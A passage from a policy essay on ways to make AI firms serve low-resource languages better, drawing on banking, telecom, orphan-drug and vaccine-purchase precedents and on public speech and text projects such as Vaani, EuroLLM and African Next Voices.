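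The method works only if nothing else that reduces poverty changed in the same states at the same times. India started large anti-poverty schemes in these years, including one that gave poor families subsidised loans through the same banks. Arvind Panagariya challenged the analysis in a published 2006 comment. Anjini Kochar (2011) studied households in Uttar Pradesh and found that better-off families gained more from the new branches than poor ones. Many borrowers also failed to repay. The rule clearly moved branches to places that had none, but researchers still dispute how much it helped the poor.

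An AI version of this duty might require a firm to support four neglected languages for each well-served one it adds. Support would be harder to verify than whether a village has a bank branch, because a developer can add Igbo to a menu in an afternoon even if the model's output only resembles Igbo. The duty would achieve little unless it set a minimum score on a test that native speakers had checked.

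### Universal service

A universal service obligation is a duty to offer a basic service to everyone, including customers who cost more to serve than they pay. American telephone companies once covered the cost of rural lines by charging more for long-distance calls. In 1996 Congress replaced this arrangement with dedicated funds. They pay for rural networks, connections to schools, libraries and rural clinics, and Lifeline, a monthly discount for poor households. Telephone companies contribute a percentage of their interstate and international revenue and usually add the charge to customers' bills.

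Daniel Ackerberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the share of poor households with a telephone would have been 4.1 percentage points lower without Lifeline and a related discount on installation. The funds for rural networks have a worse reputation. Scott Wallsten (2011) found that about 59 cents of each dollar went to companies' general and administrative expenses. Rural companies can argue that their overheads are high because they have few customers to share them, but that does not explain why a fund should pay for overheads instead of results.

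By 2025 the contribution rate was more than a third of the revenue it applies to, mainly because people have moved from telephone calls to internet services that don't contribute. The Supreme Court upheld the system in June of that year. A similar levy on AI firms would avoid the problem of a shrinking revenue base if it covered all their revenue, but not if it covered only one source, such as chatbot subscriptions.

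The European Union instead gives individuals a right to a basic bank account. Since 2016, anyone legally resident in the EU, including an asylum seeker or a person with no fixed address, has been able to demand one, free or for a reasonable fee. The European Commission had estimated that 58 million people in the EU had no account and that 25 million of them wanted one. More people have accounts now, but World Bank surveys found that the share of people with accounts in the euro area had already risen from about 90% in 2011 to 95% in 2014, so the law can't be the only cause.

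A right like this works because a bank already has the product, and one more customer costs it little. An Irish speaker who demanded equal service from an AI firm would be asking for a different product, with its own fixed cost. An individual right would suit AI better where a firm has already built a good model for the language. A firm with a good Maltese model, for example, could be required to offer it on free plans and at the same price as English.

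### The rule on broadband discrimination

Discrimination law rarely covers income, although under the segment-choice explanation low income is the main reason a firm might neglect a group. One exception is a 2021 American law that required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to prevent discrimination in broadband access based on income, as well as race, ethnicity, colour, religion and national origin.

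The FCC's 2023 rule covered disparate impact and put the burden of proof on the provider. If poor areas had slower connections, the provider had to show that "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility" prevented it from doing better. A similar burden on AI firms would force them to produce records that outsiders now lack, such as the cost of an Amharic corpus and the revenue they expected from it.

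A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 6 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026). Older statutes that cover disparate impact forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone, or contain other language about results, and the judges found nothing equivalent in the 2021 broadband law. They also held that the FCC had been wrong to include companies other than broadband providers. Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026) reports that the court left the commission with an "unfinished obligation" to adopt new rules, but these could address only intentional discrimination.

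Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule in 2023 and now chairs the FCC, welcomed the ruling. His office says in the FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era 'Digital Equity Rules'* (2026) that the rule would have made providers discriminate by protected traits. The FCC had never used the rule in a case, according to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*, so nobody can check that claim against experience. The ruling shows that if legislators in the United States want an AI law to cover unintended gaps between languages, they have to write that into the statute, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of vague words.

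### Publishing accuracy and price

Disclosure is a lighter duty because it leaves firms free to decide whom they serve. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report publicly available data on where they make mortgages. Since 1990, they have also had to report applicants' race and income and whether they refused the loan. *The Community Reinvestment Act*, published by NCRC, which employs Hill, says these data complement the public ratings, since a neighbourhood association can compare a bank's claims with its lending.

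Raw figures can mislead, though. The early race data showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants far more often, and lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected the missing details for the city. In their sample, lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Adjusting for those details reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The published data were enough to show a gap, but not to measure how much of it creditworthiness couldn't explain.

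Audits of AI products provide direct evidence that publicity can work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The errors were much more common for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' new versions and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The sample is only three companies, and they may have had other reasons to improve, but such quick progress suggests that they had overlooked the problem rather than found it too expensive to fix.

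A disclosure rule for language models could require large developers to publish:

- accuracy in each language they claim to support, on tests that native speakers have written or checked;
- the price of processing the same set of documents in each language;
- both figures for the smaller models that free users get;
- a list of the languages they have not tested.

The price figures would cost almost nothing to produce. Accuracy is harder, because small tests give uncertain results. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

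1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 11 percentage points on a test of 50 questions, 3.5 on 500 and 1 on about 6,100. Asking the same questions in two languages usually makes the estimated gap between them somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. If each question cost $10 to write and check, a test of 6,100 questions would cost $61,000 per language, which developers could share. An independent body would have to keep some of the questions secret, or firms could train their models on the answers.

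Anthropic already publishes scores for individual languages, so a duty to report them is practical. But Anthropic chose the languages and changed the test in 2026, which made progress hard to follow. A common standard would prevent that, but it might take a long time. Congress ordered a similar reporting system for small-business loans in 2010, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished the rule only in 2026, and lenders don't have to comply until 1 January 2028.

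Even where firms have decided that closing a quality gap would be unprofitable, disclosing how well models perform in each language would help a hospital in Kano choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes in Hausa.

### What European and language laws already require

The EU's AI Act imposes no general duty to serve every language equally well. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which under the European Commission's template includes a description of the languages in that content. They don't have to publish how accurate their models are in each language.

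The act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. Their training data must suit the people and places they are intended for, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and, where appropriate, how well they work for particular groups. A program for sorting Maltese job applications would therefore need to handle Maltese. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, so the duties would not cover most of the gaps that users meet.

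European law is clearer than American law in that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly prohibits discrimination based on language. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, but not private companies. A ministry that replaced its staff with a chatbot that worked badly in Irish would therefore be easier to challenge than the chatbot's developer.

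Some laws apply to software itself. Quebec's Charter of the French Language requires software on sale there to be available in French unless no French version exists. A French version must have technical characteristics at least equivalent to those of other versions, and its price may be higher only if it costs more to produce or distribute. It is unclear whether a chatbot that performs worse in French would count as equivalent. The cost exception might let a developer charge more because French text uses more tokens, even though the developer's own tokenizer vocabulary causes the difference. The exception for software with no French version keeps foreign products on sale, but a similar exception for a language with less commercial weight than French would let most firms do nothing.

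In Wales, language standards require many public bodies to make their apps work fully in Welsh and treat it no less favourably than English. The duty falls on buyers with money to spend, who can refuse suppliers whose models write poor Welsh. Since 2024, a narrower federal rule has required American hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical documents. This protects patients who can't tell that a dosage is wrong, but it doesn't improve the model.

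### Withdrawal, token compliance and higher prices

A firm can escape many of these duties by offering less. California requires businesses that negotiate certain contracts in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to provide a translation. A business that negotiates only in English does not have to provide one, so the law may discourage some businesses from hiring a Vietnamese-speaking salesperson. An AI law that applied only to languages a firm claimed to support would have the same weakness. A firm could drop Somali from its list of supported languages and not test the model in it, even though the model still answered in Somali.

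If the duty covered every language in a country, a firm could leave the country altogether. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU for months after their American launch, citing the bloc's competition law, and the EU is among the richest markets in the world. A firm will stay in a country if

profit from its existing customers there > total yearly loss on the languages it has to support.

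Suppose a firm makes $2 million a year from customers who use English in a country where ten local languages have 100,000 potential users each. In the earlier example, a language of this size could bring in at most $22,500 a year.

| Yearly cost of the duty per language | Loss on ten languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $49.8 million | The firm leaves |
| $100,000 | $775,000 | The firm stays and keeps $1.2 million |

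A modest duty can therefore help these languages more than an ambitious one. Small countries would have more bargaining power if they set shared rules, as EU members do.

Lighter duties carry the opposite risk, that firms will do just enough to pass. About 99% of American banks receive at least a "Satisfactory" rating under the Community Reinvestment Act, according to *Rethinking Community Reinvestment*, a law journal article. Third Federal, a Cleveland lender, was one of the few to fail. Regulators called its record of lending to people with low and moderate incomes "weak", although it had recently made more mortgages than any other bank in the city. The high pass rate is more likely to reflect a low standard than hard work by banks, given the weak effects that Conway and colleagues found. AI firms could meet a similar standard by translating their menus and tuning their models for the official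 test.

Prices depend on the form of the duty. A fixed cost, such as a yearly test in Igbo, gives a firm no immediate reason to charge more if it already charges whatever earns it the most. A rule that set one price per document in every language would be different. With GPT-5's vocabulary, a chat in Odia takes five times as many tokens as the same chat in English. If 1% of a provider's chats were in Odia and the rest in English, a single price that covered the average computing cost would have to be

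0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5.01 = 1.04

times the cost of an English chat, or 4% more. English speakers would pay slightly more and Odia speakers much less. The provider would also have a reason to adopt a vocabulary that splits Odia into fewer tokens.

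## Paying for supply: shared data, public models and purchase commitments

Legal duties make the firm bear the loss on an unprofitable language, but governments and charities can cover it instead. In the earlier example, improving a model for 20 million mostly poor users cost $5 million a year, and the firm could recover only $4.5 million after the cost of serving them. A funder can lower the cost of improvement by paying for data that developers share, raise the firm's revenue by paying for use, or pay someone else to build the model.

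### What each kind of support buys

In that example, one million professionals would each pay $5.50 a year and the other 19 million people $1.20. The table uses the same invented numbers to compare three kinds of support.

| Support | Best price for the provider | People served | Yearly cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Free data that saves the firm $1 million a year | $5.50 | 1 million | $1 million |
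| A payment of 6 cents per user | $1.20 | 20 million | $1.2 million |
| A public model sold for $1.20 | $1.20 | 20 million | $1 million |

With free data, the firm makes $500,000 a year if it charges $5.50 but breaks even if it charges $1.20, so it serves only the professionals. The payment per user is worth $1.2 million if everyone buys but just $60,000 if only the professionals do, which gives the firm a reason to charge less.

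The last row assumes that a public body could build a model as cheaply and as well as the firm, which is doubtful. Free data also has an advantage not shown in the table, because any number of developers can use it and competition between them may bring the price down.

### Drugs for rare diseases

Drug companies also face high fixed costs and, for some diseases, few customers. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 mainly covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It lowers a company's costs with a tax credit that originally covered half the cost of clinical trials and now covers a quarter. It also raises expected revenue, because for seven years regulators will not approve a rival's version of the same drug for the same disease.

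The economist Wesley Yin estimated in 2008 that the act increased new clinical trials for established rare diseases by 69%. Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel found that deaths from rarer diseases fell faster than other deaths after the act. Critics object to the drugs' prices, which often exceed $100,000 a year per patient, and to companies that claim the act's benefits for drugs they also sell for common conditions. Most rare diseases still have no approved treatment.

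The act works because insurers will pay a great deal for each patient, so a few thousand patients can make a drug profitable. A small Nigerian language such as Ekpeye also has few speakers, but nobody pays $100,000 a year on behalf of each one. A seven-year monopoly on AI in Ekpeye would therefore bring a firm little revenue, and a monopoly in a larger language would keep prices high. The tax credit would be easier to copy, though it is worth little to an AI firm with no taxable profit.

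### Buying vaccines in advance

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of any product that meets a set standard, and they do so before a firm invests. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation used one to pledge $1.5 billion towards a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Customers for the vaccine were numerous but poor, like speakers of Amharic or Yorùbá.

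Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how the fund paid out. A firm that promised to supply *x* million doses a year for ten years secured

share of the fund = *x* / 200,

because the expected need was 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each began with 30 million doses, which secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. In return they accepted a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. A simple subsidy per dose would have let a single supplier build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

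By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the pneumonia vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the purchase commitment, acknowledge that how much it contributed is uncertain. Their best comparison is with a rotavirus vaccine that donors bought without one. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumonia vaccine, but uptake can differ between vaccines for many reasons.

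The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020) objects that over $1.2 billion went to Pfizer and GSK, whose vaccines were already close to market, and that a cheaper Indian vaccine didn't qualify until December 2019. Kremer and colleagues reply that for a nearly finished vaccine the aim is to get factories built, and that underpaying is more dangerous than overpaying. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was at least a 4% chance that the firms would refuse the lower price.

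A fund for languages could pay a developer for each person who used its model in Yorùbá, if the model passed a test and cost no more than a set price. MSF's objection would apply here too, since Claude's Yorùbá scores rose sharply between 2024 and 2026 without any such fund. Idoma, in which the best model in *Global PIQA* scored 37%, is a more distant target. The fund would pay only if a developer succeeded, but developers would first need text and speech that may not exist. Kremer and colleagues likewise see purchase commitments as an addition to research grants, not a substitute.

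Fraud would also be easier than with vaccines. A health ministry can count doses, whereas a firm could inflate its Yorùbá usage figures with automated accounts or people who typed a single greeting. Ordinary procurement avoids much of this problem. If an Indian state bought a telephone health service in Odia, it could test the service before paying and cancel the contract if a later version got worse.

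### The Gates Foundation coalition

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced the largest joint effort so far. Its press release, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. African and Indian research groups, a Senegalese ministry and the World Bank also signed. Meta, Apple and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

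The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". The signatories write that the barrier "is no longer the technology" and that progress "requires a decision". This is close to the segment-choice explanation, and some of the firms that would have to make that decision have signed the statement. But the statement also describes a shortage of data and tests, so its main point may be only that nobody has to invent new technology. That is plausible for Hindi or Swahili, but much less certain for languages with almost no recorded speech or text.

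In the statement, the partners promise to work on shared data, tests, models that any developer can use, and protecting privacy and consent. The statement is not binding. It names no languages, sets no budget for any signatory and includes no penalty for failure. The partners left the coalition's structure, governance and programme of work to be settled over the following year. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, an Associated Press article, that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments and that the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill gaps.

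How the coalition will measure success is equally unclear. Models already produce some Swahili, so unless the partners set a minimum standard, they could say that Swahili speakers can "use AI tools" in their language today. The foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her "water has broken", which a model trained on poor data might translate as "I have thrown away water". Without a minimum standard, she would count as a user of the tool even if it made this mistake.

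The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years for AI projects, including about $100 million for language data, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026). Spread over 3.4 billion people, the language funding comes to about 3 cents each, compared with nearly €4 per Icelander from the EU project described earlier.

### Project Vaani

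Google, one of the signatories, has funded a much older effort, Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech in total, covering every district in India. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had published 31,255 hours from 158,441 people by March 2026. The recordings cover 105 languages but only 165 of India's roughly 800 districts. They average about 190 hours per district, a rate that would yield about 150,000 hours across all districts.

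Speakers look at photographs on a phone and say whatever comes to mind, in the language they use at home. The method suits people who cannot read and languages without a standard writing system, and it captures more natural speech than reading aloud. Each district needs at least 800 speakers, balanced by sex and spread across ages from 20 to 70, and each speaker may contribute at most 15 minutes. Local people transcribe a sample of the recordings.

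Organising the work by district also captures dialects. When the team trained speech models on the Hindi of one state, the models did better in nearby states than in distant ones.

Only 2,043 hours, or 6.5%, have transcripts. If each remaining hour took 30 hours of work to transcribe, as it did for Bambara, the rest would take nearly 880,000 hours. Hindi is probably faster to transcribe, but the amount of work may explain why the team chose to transcribe only 5% to 10% of the recordings. Developers can still use untranscribed speech for the first stage of training.

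A related project shows what the data can do. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *SraVaani 1.0*, trained a speech recogniser on Vaani and other public collections and compared it with three rivals. These are some of the word error rates:

| Language | SraVaani | IndicConformer | Sarvam | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.0% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Odia | 25.7% | 26.4% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
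| Maithili | 27.5% | 46.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 34.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 45.0% |
| Nyishi | 93.9% | – | 96.3% | 90.7% |

The gains are largest in languages such as Maithili and Bhojpuri, which have tens of millions of speakers but little support from other developers. There is almost no difference in Hindi, for which data was already plentiful. Part of the advantage comes from the test, because the Bhojpuri and Nyishi recordings are from Vaani and SraVaani had trained on speech that its makers collected in the same way. They acknowledge that independent recordings could give different results. None of the three rivals officially supports either language.

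SraVaani got nearly every word wrong in Nyishi, a language of north-eastern India. The training set includes 65 languages, but 13 supply 76% of the transcribed speech and 24 have less than an hour each. Including a language in a collection therefore doesn't mean that enough of it has been collected.

### Public programmes compared

India has the widest range of public work on languages. The government programme Bhashini has built models that read text aloud in Sourashtra, a minority language, according to Odisha Diary's *BHASHINI and IISc Bangaluru* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AdiVaani* (2026) describes a government platform meant to bring hundreds of tribal languages online. AI4Bharat, based at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, started earlier with the 22 languages that India's constitution lists. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes AI4Bharat's first 7,348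 hours of speech and the first speech recogniser to cover all 22 languages. The collection has since grown to about 23,700 hours.

The best evidence of quality comes from a different team's test of AI4Bharat's later model, IndicConformer. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on nearly 11 hours of Hindi from 102 districts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 19.0%, Sarvam 19.5% and the freely available IndicConformer 20.0%. OpenAI's Whisper, which is also free to download, had an error rate of 32.8%, and noise affected it much more than IndicConformer. Google helps fund Vaani, but if the test favoured Gemini, a free Indian model would be unlikely to score so close to it.

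Some of those errors are only differences in spelling. Even careful human transcribers disagreed on 10% to 13% of words. When the team accepted wording from any of three human transcripts, Gemini's error rate fell to 12.3% and IndicConformer's to 13.1%.

European projects have concentrated on text. EuroLLM, which universities and companies built with EU support, covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Four of the main tests in *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) used translations that leave out Irish, Maltese and Croatian. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on the larger model, gives scores on a common-sense test for 12 EU languages, from 68.5 in Danish to 55.8 in Hungarian, but not for Irish or Maltese. A public model could add most in those two languages because they have the least text of any official EU language, but EuroLLM's makers have published the least evidence for them.

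Switzerland's Apertus is the most open of these models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, publish its data and training methods as well as its parameters, and use only openly available text from sites that have not opted out. The national supercomputing centre supported the first version with a grant, according to *Apertus* (2025). It learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and its larger model has 70 billion parameters. By the rule used earlier, training that model took

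6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

which would cost about $13 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. Staff and failed experiments would add to this.

Apertus has scored low in independent tests. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 improves on almost every measure and that its smaller model outperforms equally open models of its size, but they acknowledge that models this open still trail the best open-weight ones. Apertus is also useful to researchers because its training data is public, so they can measure how much text in each language it was trained on.

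African programmes have worked with far less money. African Next Voices, a group led by Data Science Nigeria and universities in Kenya and South Africa, received $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation and recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages, or roughly $240 an hour. At that rate, the foundation's new $100 million would pay for about 400,000 hours. Earlier collections were much smaller. The survey *Voice of a Continent* (2025) includes one with about 600 hours each of Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa and another with under 150 hours across four Ghanaian varieties.

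| Programme | Cost | Coverage | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicConformer (India) | Hard to separate from wider public programmes | 22 languages | Within 1 point of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Hindi speech |
| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | About $1 million of computing, by the same rule | 35 languages | Uneven across languages in its makers' tests |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | About $13 million of computing | Text in over 1,000 languages | Low in independent tests |
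| African Next Voices | $2.2 million | 18 languages | Depends on who trains on the recordings |

These programmes do different jobs, so their costs can't be used to rank them. But the quality column suggests that public money has achieved the most in speech recognition, where a fairly small model can compete if it has the right recordings. A general chatbot also needs knowledge and reasoning, which require far more computing.

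### Whether large laboratories use the data

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's report on a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, describes the company's funding of African Next Voices, of Mozilla's volunteer project Common Voice, and of new recordings in 11 African languages. One of the 11 is Urhobo, which was among the languages in which models did worst in *Global PIQA*. Covering many languages does not guarantee accuracy in each of them. A one-billion-parameter version of Meta's system had an error rate of 32.2% on the Vaani test of Hindi.

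The evidence on Google is mixed. Google pays for Vaani, and several of its researchers co-wrote the project's paper. Yet Gemini 3 Flash had an average error rate of 67.8% in the 32 less common languages that the SraVaani team reported, compared with 50.2% for SraVaani. Either Google had trained Gemini 3 Flash on little of this speech, or the training did not help much. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than every other system in Hindi, but Hindi speakers are also India's largest market.

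Developers of text models publish too little about their training to settle the question. Anthropic reports results on AI4Bharat's MILU test, so it uses at least some open data for testing. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads the company's work on socially beneficial uses, told Pollard that its products "lag in many African languages in particular". A developer aware of such a gap could train on the new recordings and texts or wait for general progress to narrow it.

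The coalition could test whether its data improves commercial models by releasing it in stages. It could collect equal amounts of text in 20 languages, publish the collections for ten chosen at random, and hold back the rest for 18 months. If commercial models then improve faster in the ten published languages, developers are using the data and it helps. If models improve at the same rate in all 20, the funded data is not improving the products. Speakers of the other ten languages would wait longer, but a programme that cannot collect data for every language at once has to delay some anyway.

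CODI (2026), a group that campaigns for a more multilingual internet and signed the statement, calls on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages. Such tests are becoming easier to find. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI products on Indian accents and dialects.

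### Consent, ownership and the right to refuse

The people who supply language data may not see more of it as an improvement. Common Voice asks volunteers to record sentences and gives the recordings away. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that more than half a million people have taken part, but that as generative AI spread, some communities began to ask who profited from their recordings. Some still favoured open licences, while others wanted payment or control.

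In *Closing the gap*, Okolo and Tano (2024) argue that open licences can let companies earn money from a community's work and return nothing. They also write that police in Hungary and Romania have misused Romani translations to target young Roma. A community with that experience might reasonably prefer that no firm improve translation of its language.

Mozilla Data Collective, which grew out of Common Voice, lets data owners set a price for a collection or limit who may use it and for what purpose, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). By May 2026 more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 collections (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). Owners can now review each request before a download starts, and payments were due to follow. If an owner charges $10,000, the buyer will pay $10,500 and the owner will keep $10,000.

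Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, built its own speech recogniser, and declined to sell the recordings to outside companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from and allows uses that benefit Māori. Refusing to sell its own recordings did not prevent OpenAI from training Whisper on some Māori speech that was already public on the web, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked.

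An institution can also keep ownership of speech data when it partners with a large firm. Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, collected speech in African American English. Howard owns the dataset and decides who else may use it, while Google gets data that is scarce online.

Critics of such controls point out that they reduce the supply of data. Vaani's licence lets anyone, including companies, use its recordings as long as they give credit. SraVaani drew on 24 open collections, and a developer might have given up if each one had required a negotiated contract. Licence fees also give firms another reason to leave out a language on which they already expect to lose money. Communities can charge firms that want their language, but if no firm wants it, a public funder has to pay them.

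It is also unclear who can speak for a language. Te Hiku has strong ties to local tribes and answers to them. No organisation could consent on behalf of 95 million Swahili speakers in several countries, and perhaps a few objectors should not be able to deny everyone else a health assistant. Individual consent, which Vaani requires, may be enough for large languages, while collective control makes more sense for small communities with their own institutions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes openness as necessary but not sufficient for shared data, and contrasts Common Voice's rules with data that developers copied from the web.

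### Matching the money to the cause

| Why a model does badly | Support that addresses it | Support that does little |
|---|---|---|
| Little text or speech exists | Paid writing, recording and transcription | A purchase commitment alone |
| Data exists, but developers neither train on it nor test with it | Public tests, and grants that depend on use | More data |
| Serving the language would lose money | Payments per user, or public contracts with a minimum score | Test results alone |
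| No firm would serve it for a reasonable subsidy | A public model | Tax credits |
| Speakers do not trust the developer | Community ownership, with a right to refuse | Unrestricted open data |

Most of the money promised so far is for the first row. That suits Nyishi or Bambara, but the second and third rows probably matter more for Gujarati or Swahili, because developers already have enough text in those languages to build better models than they do now.

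A funder that does not know which row applies can combine the approaches in one contract. Suppose it pays for 500 hours of recorded Tigrinya speech, keeps 50 of those hours secret for testing, and offers $1 million to the first developer whose service reaches an agreed error rate at an agreed price. If a firm earns the $1 million, the funder learns that data and a modest payment were enough. If no firm does within three years, the funder still has the recordings and can spend the $1 million on a public model.
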